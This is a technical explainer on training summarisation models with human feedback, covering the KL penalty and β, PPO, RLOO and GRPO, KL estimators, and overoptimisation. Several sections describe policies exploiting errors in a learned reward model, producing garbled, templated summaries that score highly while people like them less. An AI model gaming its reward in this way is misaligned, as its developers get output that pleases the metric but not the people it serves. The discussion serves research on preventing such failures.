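Textbooks often call the usual order, reverse KL, "mode seeking", meaning that a model concentrates on one cluster of outputs, and call the other order, forward KL, "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues show that this description holds mainly for models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks with either order. Whether the trained policy stays varied then depends mostly on the target π*, which is determined by β, the rewards and the supervised model's probabilities.

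*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because π* gives every output some probability as long as the starting model does. The argument is formally correct but offers little protection in practice. In the example, A's probability at β = 0.1 is only about one in 80 million.

### Choosing a fixed β

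The simplest approach is to keep β fixed throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. On their normalised reward scale, a β of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation from the reward for each nat of divergence. On another scale, the same β would be a weaker or stronger penalty.

To judge a value of β, it helps to convert the penalty into reward. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy of 2020 ended 18 nats from its supervised model. At β = 0.05, the penalty for that distance is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 units of reward. To offset it, the policy's summaries must score on average at least 0.9 higher than the supervised model's. On the logit scale, a lead of 0.9 corresponds to a labeler preferring the higher-scoring summary about 71% of the time.

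β is also the price of the next nat. At the optimum, moving one nat further would raise the average reward by about β, just enough to pay for itself. At β = 0.05, the policy keeps moving as long as another nat brings at least 0.05 units of reward, an improvement that would win only 51% of comparisons. This is a very weak constraint if the reward model's errors are larger than 0.05, as the earlier tests on edited summaries suggest they often are. The formula cannot tell developers at what distance those errors take over, so they have to train policies at several values of β and have people compare the summaries.

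### Holding the distance fixed instead

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training. The controller first calculates the relative error and limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2:

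e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

It then updates the coefficient:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Suppose the target KL is 10 nats, the policy's current KL is 15 nats and β is 0.05. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller limits to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.051. If the policy's KL were 11 nats, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1% to 0.0505. When the KL is below the target, the same rule lowers β, which weakens the penalty.

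The limit stops one noisy measurement from changing β by more than 2%, but it also makes the controller slow, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. This matters at the start of training, when the policy is identical to the starting model and the divergence is 0. The controller then lowers β by 2% at every update until the divergence nears its target. If that took 100 updates, β would fall to 13% of its initial value, and the policy might overshoot the target.

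A KL target makes the scale of the reward largely irrelevant, because β adjusts to compensate if every score doubles. It also makes runs easier to compare. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats for their two style tasks but fixed values of β for their summarisation policies.

The disadvantage of a KL target is that the policy moves the same distance however little reward it gains. With a fixed β, the policy stays close to where it started if the reward model's scores leave little room for improvement. If the target is 10 nats, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy has moved that far, even if the last few nats add almost no reward. A target is therefore most useful for comparing experiments at equal distance, while a fixed β is the more natural choice when the reward has a stable scale.

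### Whether the penalty is still necessary

Much of the recent debate concerns tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with a known solution. The program replaces the reward model, and a correct answer earns its reward however unusual the text around it. The main reason for using the penalty in summarisation, to stop the policy exploiting errors in the reward model, therefore doesn't apply. The penalty might still preserve variety, protect skills the model already had, or make training more stable.

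Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They used values of β from 0.05 to 1, and lower values gave better scores in the runs that stayed stable. A strong penalty seems to limit how much the policy improves when it learns from its own latest answers and a program can mark them.

The results were different for asynchronous training, in which an older copy of the policy writes the answers while the newest version is updated. Large training runs often work this way to save time. On a number puzzle, training with no penalty became unstable when the older copy was far behind, and a β of just 0.005 kept it stable. This depended on how the penalty was calculated from samples, since two of the four methods tested were themselves unstable. The penalty's benefit here was steadier learning, which was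 unrelated to errors in a reward model.

Some recipes keep the penalty but make it extremely weak. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies one output's probability relative to another's by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. If all correct answers earn the same reward, however, the penalised objective never favours a rare correct answer over a common one. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a related problem, that training often improves a model's first attempt at a question but makes it less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts. The paper suggests that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL.

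Other researchers change the reward and keep the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the policy's own probability of the outcome, so that the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues set a quality threshold and give every output above it a bonus, which is larger for outputs the starting model gives lower probability. The bonus exactly offsets the penalty among those outputs, so the best policy makes them all equally probable. They report better quality and more diversity in language models and models that design molecules.

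That bonus would be risky for summaries scored by a learned reward model. It goes to high-scoring text to which the supervised model assigns low probability, and the reward model's scores are most likely to be wrong on such text. A meaningless summary that happened to score above the threshold would receive the largest bonus.

None of these results shows that a summariser trained on human comparisons can do without the penalty. The direct evidence for keeping it comes from older experiments, which produced gibberish in 2019 and, in 2020, summaries full of pleas for help from a policy that had optimised an earlier reward model too hard. Those experiments used small models by current standards, and a better reward model should tolerate a smaller β. But the experiments that favour a weak penalty removed the problem of an unreliable reward, so they provide little evidence about how small β can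 safely be when the reward is unreliable.

#### Moving the anchor

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the anchor, the fixed model from which it measures divergence, with the current policy. Shah and colleagues, citing Bartoldson and colleagues, note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

If the reward stays the same, resetting the anchor to the trained policy and training to the optimum again has the same effect as lowering β. By the formula for π*, the first round gives a policy proportional to π_SFT(y) e^(r/β). The second round uses that policy as its anchor and multiplies by e^(r/β) again, so the result is proportional to π_SFT(y) e^(2r/β). A single round with half the β would give the same policy. In the three-summary example, two rounds at β = 1 give the probabilities in the row for β = 0.5, and ten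 rounds give those in the row for β = 0.1.

Developers may want this gradual loosening when the reward comes from an automatic checker. With a learned reward model, however, each reset lets the policy move further from the summaries the labelers judged, even though the measured divergence returns to zero. Resets are therefore safer if people first compare the new policy's summaries and the researchers retrain the reward model on those comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues collected such comparisons in 2020 but still measured the penalty relative to the original supervised model.

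## Updating the policy with PPO

The 2019 and 2020 projects both trained their policies with PPO, which John Schulman and four co-authors published in 2017. In each batch, the policy summarises a few hundred posts, the reward model scores the summaries, and PPO uses the scores to update the policy in several small steps. Those summaries are then discarded, and the updated policy writes new ones.

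The policy picks its tokens at random, so the program cannot calculate how a small change in the weights would improve a summary already written. It can calculate how the change would affect the probability of writing that summary again. The average reward is Σ π(y)R(y), and ∇π equals π∇ln π, so for a fixed reward the gradient is

∇E[R] = E[R(y) ∇ln π(y|x)]

The policy gradient update samples summaries and raises the log probability of each in proportion to its reward. (The KL penalty makes the reward depend on the policy's weights too, but the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero.) Used directly, this update is very noisy. If every summary in a batch has a positive reward, it raises the probability of all of them, including the poor ones. It also gives every token in a summary the same credit. PPO improves on both points.

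### A reward for each token

The reward model gives one score to a whole summary. The KL penalty, however, is the log of a ratio of products, so it splits into a separate penalty for each token:

reward for token t = −β ln[π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)/π_SFT(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The last token also receives the reward model's score.

In an example summary of four tokens, the log ratios are 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6, β is 0.05 and the score is 1.5. The first token is e⁰·⁵, or 1.65, times as probable under the policy as under the supervised model, and its reward is −0.05 × 0.5 = −0.025. The second token's reward is −0.005. The third is less probable under the policy than under the supervised model, so its reward is positive, at 0.01. The fourth token's reward is the score minus a penalty of 0.03, or 1.47. The rewards total 1.45, which equals the score minus 0.05 times the summed log ratio of 1.0.

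### The value function and the advantage

To judge whether 1.45 is good, PPO needs to know what reward to expect. A second network, the value function, reads the post and the summary so far and predicts the sum of the rewards still to come. Write Vₜ for its prediction just before token t. Once the policy has written the token, the prediction changes, and the difference between the new outlook and the old one is

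δₜ = Rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

where Rₜ is the token's reward and V is zero after the last token. The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less. Stiennon and colleagues set it to 1, which makes sense when nearly all the reward arrives at the end.

The advantage of a token estimates how much better the outcome was than expected because the policy chose that token. PPO calculates it backwards from the end of the summary:

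Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here are the advantages for the four-token summary, with invented predictions and the 2020 setting of λ = 0.95.

| Token | Log ratio | Reward | Predicted reward before the token | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.80 | 0.275 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 1.10 | −0.405 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.010 | 0.70 | 0.310 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.470 | 1.00 | 0.470 | 0.47 |

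The second token shows what λ does. After the policy wrote it, the prediction fell from 1.10 to 0.70. With λ = 0, the advantage would be δ alone, −0.405, and training would make the token less probable. With λ = 1, the advantage would be the reward received from that token onwards minus the prediction, 1.475 − 1.10 = 0.375, and training would make the token more probable because the summary turned out better than predicted. The lower λ is, the more the advantage depends on accurate predictions rather than on how one randomly sampled summary turned out. At λ = 0.95, PPO relies mostly on the outcome. Even so, in a 40-token summary only 14% of the last token's δ reaches the first token's advantage, because 0.95³⁹ is 0.14.

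The value function learns from the same batch, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

### The clipped step

Sampling summaries is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the summaries. PPO tracks the change with a ratio for each token,

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)/π_old(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

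where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. It then maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 project with open models and set ε to 0.2, which keeps the clipped ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

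Suppose the policy gave the first token a probability of 0.30 when it wrote the summary. Its advantage is positive, so the first step raises that probability. Once the probability passes 0.36, the clipped term stops growing and the token's gradient becomes zero. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the probability has dropped by 20%.

The minimum in the formula matters when a token's probability moves the wrong way. If updates for other tokens push the first token's probability down to 0.21, its ratio is 0.7. The unclipped term is then smaller than the clipped one, so the minimum selects it, and its gradient pushes the probability back up. Once the probability passes 0.36, clipping removes the token's own gradient, but updates for other tokens can still raise the probability further because all tokens share the same weights.

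### Why PPO needs both clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but relative to different models. Clipping discourages large changes from the policy that generated the current batch, which is different for each batch, while the KL penalty discourages moving away from the supervised model, which stays fixed throughout training.

Clipping therefore does almost nothing to limit the policy's total distance from the supervised model. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends up 6.2 times as probable, and a training run has thousands of batches. Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from their supervised model, even though clipping was used throughout.

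The KL penalty does little to limit the size of a single step. Its gradient is zero when the policy equals the supervised model, so it provides no resistance at the start of training. One large step based on a few hundred noisy scores could damage the policy before the penalty had any effect. Even with clipping, the probability of a whole summary can change greatly in one step. If every token in a 40-token summary became 20% more probable, the summary would become about 1,470 times as probable.

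### Settings and cost

Huang and colleagues kept most of the 2020 settings but used a single learning rate for every model and every stage of training.

| Setting | 2020, 1.3B | 2020, 6.7B | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries written in training | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Summaries per batch | 512 | 256 | 512 |
| Passes through each batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Initial learning rate | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
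| β | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The learning rate falls linearly during training. The 2020 team chose the starting learning rates from a few small experiments and a rough extrapolation to the larger model. It also found that storing the weights as 32-bit rather than 16-bit numbers improved reinforcement learning.

A million summaries make about 1,950 batches of 512. The 2020 team drew on the larger set of 287,790 posts, less 5% held back, so the policy summarised each post between three and four times. Huang and colleagues guessed that the team had reused the 116,722 posts from supervised training, so they used those and went through them between eight and nine times. The 2020 paper's appendix contradicts this guess, which means Huang and colleagues' policies were trained on less varied posts than the original policies.

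Training the larger policy took 320 GPU-days, or about 28 GPU-seconds per summary. Much of this compute is needed because the program runs four networks: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the supervised model. In 2020 all four were the same size, so they had about 27 billion parameters in total for the larger policy.

#### A separate network for the value function

The 2019 project saved memory by using one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks, because updates to the value function early in training could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. The value function is inaccurate at first, so its updates are large, and in a shared network they also change the weights the policy uses to write summaries.

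The policy trained with separate networks earned clearly more reward than the policy trained with the other design. This reward was the reward model's score, so the result shows that separate networks optimise better, but it does not directly measure whether people preferred the summaries.

A separate value network can also start as a copy of the reward model, which has already learned something about summary quality. This helps only at the end of a summary, because the reward model's training adjusts its output only at the final token. Huang and colleagues found that its outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative. In one example, they run from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the last. The value network therefore has to learn sensible predictions for earlier tokens during PPO.

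### An open reproduction

OpenAI released the 1.3-billion-parameter models and the comparisons, but other researchers had struggled to reproduce its training results. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the whole procedure with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained three sizes with four random seeds each and also reported the failed runs. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 instead of human labelers to choose between each policy's summaries and the reference summaries.

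| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on human choices | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Policy's result, judged by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% | Two runs beat the reference less than 20% of the time |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% | Better than OpenAI's released 1.3B policy |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% | Best run beat the reference nearly 80% of the time |

The results support the 2020 finding that larger models gain more from the method, although a language model's judgements are weaker evidence than people's. The optimisation itself succeeded in the two failed 1B runs, which reached a higher penalised reward than the other runs while producing strings of words run together without spaces. The smallest reward model was unreliable from the start, as its preferences matched GPT-3.5's less than half the time. Better PPO settings might have slowed the damage but could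 not have corrected the reward model.

#### Details that affected training

The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, several of which concern the token that marks the end of a summary. The reward model gives a meaningful score only at this token, so a summary without one has no valid score. The policy always generates a fixed number of tokens, and the program cuts the text at the first end token. If there is none, the summary gets a fixed score of −1, which also discourages long summaries. Huang and colleagues inferred this rule from the 2019 code.

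This rule depends on the scale of the scores. For one post in the paper, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the supervised model's summary at −3.4 and the reference summary at −1.7, so an unfinished summary with a score of −1 would beat both. Shifting the scores so that reference summaries average zero does not prevent this, because comparisons do not determine the overall level of scores for each post.

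A related mistake happens earlier, in supervised training. Programmers often use the end token to pad short texts to a common length, then exclude padding from the loss. This also excludes the real end token, so the model never learns to write it and its summaries run on. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token.

They also switched off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time, so the ratio ρ differs from 1 before any update and the log ratios in the KL penalty become unreliable.

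PPO usually standardises the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and variance 1, which keeps step sizes steady. Some code also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues tested this reward scaling, the summaries became shorter and GPT-3.5 chose them less often.

### Methods without a value network

The value function estimates the expected reward. The program can estimate it with less compute by sampling several summaries of the same post from the policy and comparing each summary's reward with the others'.

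REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts from each summary's reward the average reward of the other summaries in its group. For K summaries,

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

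If four summaries of a post have scores of 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.1, then, ignoring the KL penalty, RLOO gives them advantages of 1.13, 0.20, −0.33 and −1.00, and GRPO gives them 1.45, 0.26, −0.43 and −1.28. The two sets of advantages are proportional, and both methods apply a summary's advantage to every token in it.

Now suppose the four scores were a hundred times closer together. RLOO's advantages would shrink a hundredfold, but GRPO's would stay the same. This could speed up learning when a reward model gives the policy's summaries nearly equal scores. But a gap of 0.007 between two summaries probably reflects noise in the reward model more than any difference in quality, and GRPO would give it as much weight as a gap of 0.7. GRPO's rescaling is therefore a bigger risk for summaries than for mathematics answers, because a program that marks answers right or wrong produces no such tiny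 gaps.

Both methods remove one of the four networks and can keep the rest of PPO. GRPO, for example, keeps the clipped ratio, although clipping has no effect if the program takes only one gradient step per batch, because the ratio is then always 1. The drawback of removing the network is that all tokens share the credit equally. This probably matters little for a 40-token summary with one score at the end, but more for a mathematical argument thousands of tokens long.

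### Where to put the KL penalty

GRPO also changed where the KL penalty is applied, which had unexpected effects. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. When the penalty is in the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number, like the score, and makes heavily penalised tokens less probable. If the penalty is in the loss, the program differentiates its formula instead.

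The program also has to estimate the penalty from the tokens the policy happened to write. In a 2020 blog post, Schulman described three estimators. If d is the log of the policy's probability for a token divided by the supervised model's, they are

k1 = d

k2 = d²/2

k3 = e⁻ᵈ − 1 + d

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) uses the k1 estimator of the KL divergence in its reward. This estimator has the correct average but is negative for any token that the policy makes less probable than the reference model does. The k3 estimator also has the correct average, is never negative and usually varies less, so it became the standard choice for GRPO.

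An estimator of the divergence can be correct on average and still train the policy wrongly. In the earlier example, a model choosing between two words moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), a divergence of 0.193 nats. The gradient of this divergence with respect to the log odds of the first word is 0.222. Because the gradient is positive, the penalty pulls the first word's probability back towards 0.5.

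| Estimator | If the policy writes the first word | If it writes the second | Average | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the penalty disappears. The supervised model's probabilities are fixed, so the gradient of k1 is just ∇ln π, and its average over the policy's own tokens is

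Σ π ∇ln π = Σ ∇π = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the effects cancel on average. Each sample still changes the weights, which adds noise to training without restraining the policy.

When k3 is used in the reward, its gradient in this example is negative, so it pushes the policy further from the supervised model. The rare second word has by far the larger penalty, 0.584, so training makes it even rarer. k3 pushes the policy toward the supervised model when it is used in the loss, but its gradient of 0.300 is that of the divergence in the other order, KL(π_SFT‖π).

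#### Experiments with k1 and k3

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions on the two models they trained to solve mathematics problems. They used RLOO with five answers per question.

With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of β. With k1 in the loss, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was unstable at three of the four values tested, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was unstable at some of them. When its training stayed stable, the Qwen model did about as well as with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient.

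The other two combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were both stable, but k1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model's scores with k1 in the reward were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests than with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama gained more in mathematics (16%) than in the sciences (4%). The researchers could not explain the advantage from their measurements of divergence and variety. They also found that putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss gives a correct gradient, and that these versions also beat k3 in the loss alone.

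The experiments did not include k2. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes a squared penalty of this kind as biased and as an approximation to a different measure of divergence. This is true of k2's average value, as the 0.172 in the table shows. But Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove that k2 in the loss has the correct gradient for a single token, provided that the current policy generated it. A program can therefore report k3 as its measure of divergence and train on k2's gradient, a combination that the training library verl offers.

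#### The effect on later tokens

The proof for k2 treats the summary so far as fixed, but an early token changes what the policy writes next, and so changes the later penalties. Yao and colleagues show that a penalty in the loss leaves out this effect, whichever estimator it uses. PPO's version includes it, because a token's advantage depends on all the rewards that follow. In the four-token example, the first token's own penalty is 0.025, but the penalties from that token to the end add up to 0.05.

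Their remedy is to calculate GRPO's advantage from the score alone and then, for each token, subtract β times the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end. They tested it on mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. With the remedy, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 96.1% of one standard test, compared with 90.2% with the usual penalty in the loss. Results for a 4-billion-parameter model were mixed. On one competition test, it solved 42.2% with the remedy and 50.9% with the usual penalty.

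They also tried subtracting the penalty from the reward before GRPO's rescaling, and training collapsed at all three model sizes. A likely cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If every answer to a question is correct, the rewards differ only in their penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns those small differences into full-sized advantages, and β cancels out. The effect would be less extreme for summaries, whose scores are seldom identical. Shah and colleagues succeeded with k1 in the reward, but they used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

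### Current practice

By 2025, methods without a value network had become very common for tasks where a program can check the answer. Yao and colleagues date their rise to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Shah and colleagues describe k3 in the loss as a popular configuration. Some developers have dropped the penalty for these tasks, and the training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its option for a penalty in the loss.

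For summaries scored by a learned reward model, the newer results favour the 2020 choice of putting k1 in the reward. RLOO can use k1 this way unchanged and needs no memory for a value network, which makes it a sensible first choice for a new project. But none of these comparisons trained a summariser, and PPO remains the method whose summaries human readers have evaluated. Current libraries may default to a penalty in the loss, so it is worth checking their settings. Shah and colleagues list the options that put k1 in the reward for the widely used libraries verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

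## Deciding when to stop optimising

PPO can keep raising the reward model's score long after people start to like the summaries less, a stage called overoptimisation. Developers can't tell from the score alone when this stage begins, so they need other evidence to decide when to stop.

### How quality rose and fell in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using a range of β values. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers plotted the results beside the preference rates the reward model predicted.

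At first, more optimisation led labellers to choose the policies' summaries more often. The rate at which they chose them then fell below the reward model's prediction and began to drop, while the predicted rate kept rising. By the end, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The researchers print samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. Over a 50-token summary, that is 5 nats per token, so a typical token is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the supervised model. The sample for a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest includes a complaint of harm "both financially and relationally", profanity about the landlord's behaviour and, at the end, "pls halp".

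The policy used much the same template for other posts. In one sample, someone who wants to learn gymnastics also "stubbornly postponees" it, and the samples about a roommate's rent and about questions over old scars both include attempted compromises. The researchers note that the samples still convey the gist of each post. Each part of the template resembles something useful in a summary of a personal problem, such as the conflict, the attempts to solve it, the consequences and the request for advice. The reward model had probably learned to reward these parts but had never had to score them in such garbled language. The most heavily optimised summaries in its training data came from a PPO policy at 1.8 nats and from best-of-63 selection at 3.2 nats.

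### The distance each β produced

The paper lists the KL divergence that six PPO policies reached.

| Policy | Reward model | β | KL from supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | First version | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 1.3B | Earlier version, used in the experiment above | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 1.3B | Same | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 1.3B | Same | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| 1.3B | Final version | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| 6.7B | Final version, 6.7B | 0.05 | 14.0 |

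Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the distance fivefold. The formula for the best policy predicts a similar, fourfold increase if the scores of the supervised model's summaries follow a normal distribution. The best policy then lies s²/(2β²) nats from the supervised model, where s is the standard deviation of the scores.

β is therefore a sensitive control. Lowering it from 0.07 to 0.05 looks like a minor change, but it doubled the distance. The same β also took the two final policies to different distances, so developers should record the KL divergence that each run reaches and not rely on β to indicate it.

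### Best-of-N as a milder form of optimisation

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N summaries from the supervised model, optimises against the reward model without training a policy. Stiennon and colleagues calculated its distance from the supervised model with the formula

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the KL formula for best-of-N sampling, let u be the share of the supervised model's summaries that score below a given summary. For a random summary from that model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, u has density Nuᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(Nuᴺ⁻¹) under this density, which equals ln N plus N − 1 times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/N, so the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

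The distance is 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64, 5.2 for N = 512 and 6.6 for N = 2,048. Because it grows with the logarithm of N, best-of-N can't move very far in practice. Reaching the 18 nats of the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy would require sampling about 180 million summaries per post.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model, ln N − (N−1)/N, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model can write two outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-64 almost always returns the better one, so its true divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.2. In this example, the gap grows without limit as N increases.

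The formula is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to include repeats. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If that probability is one in a million, the error for N = 64 is at most 0.008 nats. For N = 2,048 the bound is 8.4 nats, which is larger than the formula's own value and therefore not useful. The formula is least reliable for short, simple posts that the model nearly always summarises in the same few ways.

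When a best-of-N policy and a PPO policy had the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues report this without giving figures. The two distances are not quite comparable, because the team drew the best-of-N samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and the formula measures distance from that sharpened distribution.

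PPO can also increase KL divergence through changes that don't affect the reward, such as a habit of choosing one synonym over another. A KL divergence that is safe for PPO may therefore be too large for best-of-N. The choice between the methods also depends on compute, because best-of-64 has to write and score 64 summaries for each request, whereas PPO uses most of its compute once, in training.

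### Optimising against ROUGE

Best-of-N also allows a fair comparison of quality measures, because it uses only the order of the scores, not their scale. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. They then selected the best summary according to each of four measures: ROUGE, the two final reward models, and an earlier reward model trained on about three quarters as much data. Labelers compared the selected summaries with the reference summaries.

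When summaries were selected by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and lower than when they were selected by the reward models, and then appeared to fall much faster. ROUGE did worse even though it scores each summary against the human-written reference for that post, which the reward models never see. Fixed formulas can therefore be overoptimised too, and a learned reward can be optimised further than a fixed formula before quality falls.

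### Curves for predicting the peak

Tracing a whole curve with human labels is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They treated this "gold" model's score as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. After holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing, they trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and measured the gold score.

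If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficient a controls the initial gain, and b controls how strongly overoptimisation reduces the gain. These are α and β in the paper, where β is not the KL coefficient. Each method has its own coefficients. The table uses invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, and a = 0.7 and b = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

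| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 36 | 6 | −1.20 | 1.51 |

With these values, best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), or about 37 nats, and its gold score falls to 1.24 by 100 nats. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the responses and to make them worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods' curves were much more similar, which agrees with the 2020 result at equal reward.

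The researchers chose these formulas to fit the data and did not derive them from theory. The formula for reinforcement learning fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they could withstand more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons helped, but training four times on 2,000 didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds more widely, developers could use a small policy to find the KL divergence at which to stop optimising a larger one, though two sizes are weak evidence.

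The averages are smooth, but results on single prompts are erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment treats them as true quality. It measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model they were trained to imitate, so it can't detect errors in the training labels themselves, like those caused by the shortcuts that human labelers took in 2019.

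### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, stronger ones kept the policy closer to its starting point, but it earned the same gold score as an unpenalised policy that had moved equally far. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They liken the penalty's effect to early stopping and warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

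If summarisation works the same way, developers don't need to train a separate policy for each β. They could save checkpoints (copies of the policy at intervals during one run) and ask people to judge those. The penalty would still make the peak harder to miss. Without it, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty may have come from policies that had gone far past their peak.

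### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

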